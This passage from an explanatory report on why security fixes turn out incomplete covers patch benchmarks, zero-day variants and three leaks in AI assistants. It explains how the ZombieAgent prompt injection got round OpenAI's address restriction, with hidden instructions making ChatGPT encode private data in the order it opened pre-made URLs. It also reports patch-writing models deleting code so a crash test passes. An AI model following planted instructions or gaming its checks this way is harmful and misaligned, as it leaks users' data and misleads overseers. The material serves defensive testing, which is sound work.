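Meta (2025) built the AutoPatchBench benchmark from 136 flaws in C and C++ programs. Each flaw was found by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many partly random inputs until it crashes. For 113 of the simpler flaws, Meta gave language models the crash report and the relevant code. Its patch generator accepted a patch if the program still compiled and no longer crashed on the original input.

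The patches then went through two stronger tests: ten more minutes of fuzzing, and a comparison of the patched program's internal state with that of the version its own developers had repaired. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, 61.1% of the flaws (about 69) got a patch that passed the basic check, but only 5.3% (6) got one that passed all the tests.

Security experts also reviewed 44 patches from another model, Llama 4 Maverick, that had passed both the basic check and the fuzzing. They accepted five. The comparison of internal states, the strongest automatic test, had passed those five and seven that the experts rejected, so most of the patches it passed were wrong.

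The share of flaws that stayed open could be lower than 90%, because Meta also counted a patch as incorrect if it closed the flaw but broke the program. Some models "cheated" by removing code so that the crash couldn't happen. A permission filter that returned nothing to anyone would be a similar failure, and it would show up in Ana's run. The two models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and Meta's patch generator was deliberately basic.

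In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring negative access by testing whether a different attack could still exploit the same flaw after a patch. They used 101 publicly catalogued flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. One AI agent wrote a working exploit from a description of each flaw, and a second agent changed the program until that exploit failed. The first agent then looked for another way to exploit the patched program. Separate software ran every exploit, so neither agent could judge its own success.

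In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent broke a patch that had already stopped the original exploit. With three other models, the share ranged from 31% to 47%. Each successful attack became a permanent test for the patching agent, and the process repeated for up to four rounds. The repaired patches were not clearly harder to break. Of the 41 patches that went into a second round, 37% failed again, and four runs were still producing new attacks when the last round ended.

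Some of the new attacks may have been the old one in a different encoding, because the software rejected only exact repeats. The researchers therefore call 41% an upper limit on the share of runs with a truly different attack. The distinction matters less for access control, since a re-encoded request that gets Ben the salary file still shows that the fix failed.

The researchers also wrote 324 attacks that the official fixes block, and hid them from both agents. Patches from the full process blocked an average of 84.7% of these attacks per flaw, compared with 78.1% for patches that the same model wrote in one pass without an exploit. The full process cost $2.09 per flaw, and the single pass cost $0.45. Patches from the full process blocked every hidden attack for only 76 of the 101 flaws. LoopRepair, an earlier system that checks its patches with a single crashing input, accepted patches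 for 30 of 40 flaws, but blocked every hidden attack for only 10 of the 39 flaws that the researchers could score.

A patch can also be incomplete even when a search for new attacks fails. For one flaw, the patching agent closed only the path that the first exploit used, and the attacking agent found no way around the patch. The single-pass patch for the same flaw had covered more paths.

How a study treats unclear results can also matter. In its comparison, Meta counted two versions of a program as matching if both timed out. Iranmanesh and colleagues recorded each attack as successful, blocked or inconclusive, and gave no credit for inconclusive ones. The second rule is safer for Ben's tests, because a search that times out returns no salaries whether or not the filter works.

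#### Gaps in official fixes

Human developers also leave gaps in their fixes. For 40 of the 101 flaws, Iranmanesh and colleagues found at least one attack that still worked after the official fix. The researchers themselves judged which surviving attacks belonged to the original flaw, so some of these gaps are open to dispute. But developers later closed 14 of them, up to nine and a half years after the first fix.

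The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and an attacker could put a file named `../escape.txt` in an archive to make the library write outside the destination folder. In 2016, the developers added a check that rejected any file whose full path didn't begin with the folder's path. This blocked the reported exploit, but if the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the check still allows `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which is in a different folder but begins with the same characters. The developers fixed this in 2025 by comparing paths up to a folder boundary. AWS's sample code for folder permissions has the same weakness if an administrator leaves off the final slash.

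*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) gives a more general explanation. A patch may stop a crash where it appeared but leave the underlying fault reachable by other routes. Replaying the exploit can't distinguish this patch from one that removes the fault. In the salary assistant, the leak appeared in the document search, but the underlying fault was that the assistant read documents under its own account, so the file tool leaked too.

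### Variants that attackers used

Attackers exploit flaws related to ones that vendors already know about. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days (flaws exploited before a patch is available) detected in 2022 were variants of publicly known flaws. That is 41%, up from 25% in 2020. Eight of the 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in the previous two years. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero security team, had counted at least nine variants among the 18 zero-days found by mid-June that year.

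Google considers a patch complete only if it is correct, meaning nobody can exploit the flaw any longer, and comprehensive, meaning it covers every place where the flaw occurs. Google says vendors often block only the path that the sample exploit used. By this standard, the salary assistant's filter was correct for the document search but not comprehensive.

Not every variant results from an incomplete fix. In two of the 17 cases, the vendor had fixed the flaw and later reintroduced it. Running the original exploit against every release might have caught both regressions. Google also says that part of the increase since 2020 could come from better detection of variants.

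The 2022 figures may be out of date. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days in 2025 but doesn't give the number of variants.

The 41% is also a share of exploited flaws, not of fixes. If vendors patched 2,000 flaws and attackers later exploited variants of 17 of them, fewer than 1% of the patches would have had an exploited variant, even if those variants made up 17 of the year's 41 zero-days. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, cites an earlier study that did measure a share of patches. In that study, about 7% of security patches did not fully fix the flaw, and another 5% introduced a new one.

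### What carries over to LLM applications

The way fixes fail generalizes better than the percentages do, because an enforced fix is ordinary code, and its developers may test it only against the exploit they had when they wrote it.

LLM applications may also have more routes around a fix. Each flaw in these benchmarks is in a single program, but different teams may run an assistant's index, memory store and mail server.

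It is often easier to tell whether an access fix has worked than whether an ordinary bug fix has, because a rule such as "Engineers cannot read the salary file" settles in advance most questions about what the program should do. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes PatchDiff, an audit of 877 ordinary bug patches that had already passed a benchmark's tests. Running all the developers' own tests showed that 68 were wrong. Newly generated tests found suspicious differences between 260 patches and the reference repairs, and the developers' tests had missed 215 of those. Reviewers examined 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, partly because nobody had specified what the program should do with the new inputs.

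*The History Is the Detector* (2026) uses a stronger check than replaying the exploit after the patch. The exploit must work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again when the researchers remove the patch. This is the same idea as testing the old build and then switching off the filter in the new one. All 23 patches in a small trial passed, although the results came from the AI agent's own record of its runs. The check shows that the patch stopped the exploit, but doesn't test other paths. A behavioural fix would also need many runs at each of the three stages.

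Three published cases describe incomplete protection in widely used assistants. The last column of each table below gives a reconstructed test that could have found the gap.

### GitHub pages that Copilot still returned

In August 2024, researchers at the security company Lasso saw a LinkedIn post claiming that ChatGPT was exposing data from private GitHub repositories. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reports that the repository in the post had once been public and that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still listed its pages. ChatGPT could not access the contents, but it made up plausible ones based on the repository's name. A tester who counted any convincing answer as a leak would have been wrong, and a canary would have prevented the mistake.

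Lasso then found one of its own repositories in Bing's index. Someone had briefly made it public by accident, and Bing had saved a copy during that time. GitHub now showed outsiders a "not found" page, but Microsoft Copilot returned the repository's real contents, apparently from Bing's copy.

To measure the scale, Lasso listed organisations' repositories that had been public at any time in 2024 and kept those that GitHub no longer showed. It then searched for saved copies in Bing's cache. The data it extracted came from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations and included more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets. TechCrunch reports that data from more than 20,000 repositories was accessible through Copilot, but Lasso describes counting copies in Bing's cache, not asking Copilot about each repository.

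Lasso reported the issue to Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft classified it as low severity because of its "low impact" and said the caching was acceptable. It still removed the links to cached pages from Bing and closed the web address that served them. Lasso says in its research account that this happened within two weeks, but dates the change to January 2025 in its announcement.

After Microsoft's change, people could no longer open the saved pages themselves, but the data was still there and they could ask Copilot for it. On 14 January 2025, after the change, Lasso asked Copilot about a repository that had disappeared from GitHub after Microsoft took legal action against a group using the tool it contained. Copilot returned code from the repository.

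| What the fix changed | Check that would have passed | Path that stayed open | Negative-access test (reconstruction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft removed Bing's links to saved pages and closed the address that served them | Try to open a saved page in a browser | Copilot's access to the saved data | Put a canary in a public test repository and wait until Copilot returns it. Make the repository private, apply the fix and ask Copilot again |

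Waiting for Copilot to return the canary is the positive control, which matters here because Bing may take some time to save the page.

Microsoft's position has some merit, because anyone could have copied the code while it was public. No change to Bing or Copilot could ensure that outsiders can't obtain it, which is why Lasso told the affected organisations to replace any exposed keys. A narrower claim would be that Microsoft's products no longer provide the contents of repositories that GitHub has stopped showing. The January retest refutes that claim with a single example, but it doesn't show how many of the 20,580 repositories Copilot could still read.

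### ChatGPT and addresses prepared in advance

ChatGPT can connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, so it may read private data and an attacker's hidden instructions in the same conversation. In the ShadowLeak attack, hidden instructions made ChatGPT add private data to a web address and open that address, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, even if the instructions told it to add something. Radware's description does not make clear whether code enforced this rule or the model had learned to follow it.

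Radware found that an attacker could prepare several addresses in advance and have ChatGPT send information by opening them in a particular order. ChatGPT never altered an address, so it followed OpenAI's rule, which limited what each address could contain but did not stop a series of requests from revealing information. A sequence of $m$ requests to $n$ addresses can carry any of $n^m$ messages. Ten addresses and six requests allow a million messages, enough to identify any salary below £1 million to the nearest pound.

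A second restriction had a similar gap. It stopped ChatGPT from using its saved memory after it had used a connected service in the same conversation. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use its memory first and then a connected service, and showed how an attacker could exploit this to keep stealing data in later conversations.

Radware reported the problems on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack and forwarded the report to OpenAI on 30 September. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Radware doesn't explain what that last fix changed.

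| What the fix changed | Check that would have passed | Path that stayed open | Negative-access test (reconstruction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT could no longer alter web addresses | Repeat ShadowLeak and look for private data in an address | The choice and order of unaltered addresses | Use two test mailboxes that differ only in the canary. Give ChatGPT several addresses on the tester's server and compare the requests over repeated runs |
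| ChatGPT could not use memory after a connected service | Use a connected service, then memory | Memory first, then a connected service | Try the features in both orders and check outbound traffic for the canary |

A simpler version of the first test would count any request to the tester's server as a failure. This would catch the attack without anyone having to work out the code, but would also flag harmless visits to links in emails.

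This account comes from Radware, which sells security products and uses the same page to recruit customers for a trial of its protection for AI agents. Radware says an improved version of the attack worked 100% of the time, but doesn't give the number of attempts. It describes demonstrations and doesn't report any theft of real users' data by this method. The gap in the rule is still easy to understand, and it exists even if the attack sometimes fails.

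### A label rule that missed two mail folders

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside office programs such as Word and Outlook. Companies can label an email "Confidential" and set a rule to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label. In January 2026, Copilot's chat feature was summarising some labelled emails despite such rules.

Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that Microsoft confirmed an error in its code, first detected on 21 January, and began rolling out a fix in early February. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* says that the rules did not take effect in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* says that inboxes were unaffected, but presumes that Copilot could also read incoming messages if a sent reply included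 the earlier thread. A quoted message in Sent Items is a derived copy, so protecting the original in the inbox may not be enough.

In a statement published by WFMD, Microsoft says that the affected emails were ones the user had written and kept in their own folders. If so, the fault would not have let one employee read another's email, and a test that checked only for that would have missed it. The company's rule applied to Copilot, so a negative-access test has to name Copilot as the principal.

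| What the rule was meant to do | Check that would have passed | Path that stayed open | Negative-access test (reconstruction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Copilot from processing emails labelled "Confidential" | Ask Copilot about a labelled email in the inbox | Labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts | Put a labelled email with its own canary in every mail folder, and an unlabelled one beside it as a positive control. Ask Copilot about each email |

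The other two cases involved a fix for an earlier leak, but no such fix is known here. The rule may never have worked in those two folders, or a later update may have broken it. TechInformed reports that public copies of Microsoft's incident notices omit when the defect began, how many organisations it affected and how many emails Copilot processed. If an update caused the fault, the test in the table would have found it only if someone had rerun it after that update.

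### How often fixes fail

These cases show how protection can fail, but not how often, because researchers and journalists usually publish only when Copilot exposes private data after a fix.

Selective publication can make incomplete fixes look much more common than they are. Suppose companies make 1,000 access fixes, of which 100 are incomplete, and researchers write about 20 of the incomplete fixes but only 9 of the 900 complete ones. Then 20 of the 29 fixes in published accounts (69%) are incomplete, although the true rate is 10%.

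Some kinds of failure are also more likely than others to become public. Anyone can test Copilot or ChatGPT, and security companies gain publicity by finding problems in well-known products, but few outsiders can test an internal salary assistant. Problems that users can see are also more likely to be made public. According to Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, a repost of a practitioner's article, customers were the first to report the confidential-email fault. An employee who quietly obtains a colleague's salary has no reason to report it, so there could be many more failures than have been published.

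The benchmarks avoid part of this problem because researchers choose the flaws before they know which patches will fail. Iranmanesh and colleagues' 41 failures came from a fixed list of 101 flaws, so they can give a failure rate for that list. But the list includes only flaws they could reproduce in working copies of the software, and none are in LLM applications, so the rate doesn't apply to the salary assistant.

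A company could estimate its own rate of incomplete fixes by listing every access fix it makes and running a negative-access test on each one. If 4 of the first 30 fixes were incomplete, the estimate would be 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 31%, assuming that the 30 were typical of its fixes. The estimate would still leave out gaps that the tests couldn't find. Developers would have to list each fix before anyone tested it, or the failures would again be the ones most likely to be recorded.
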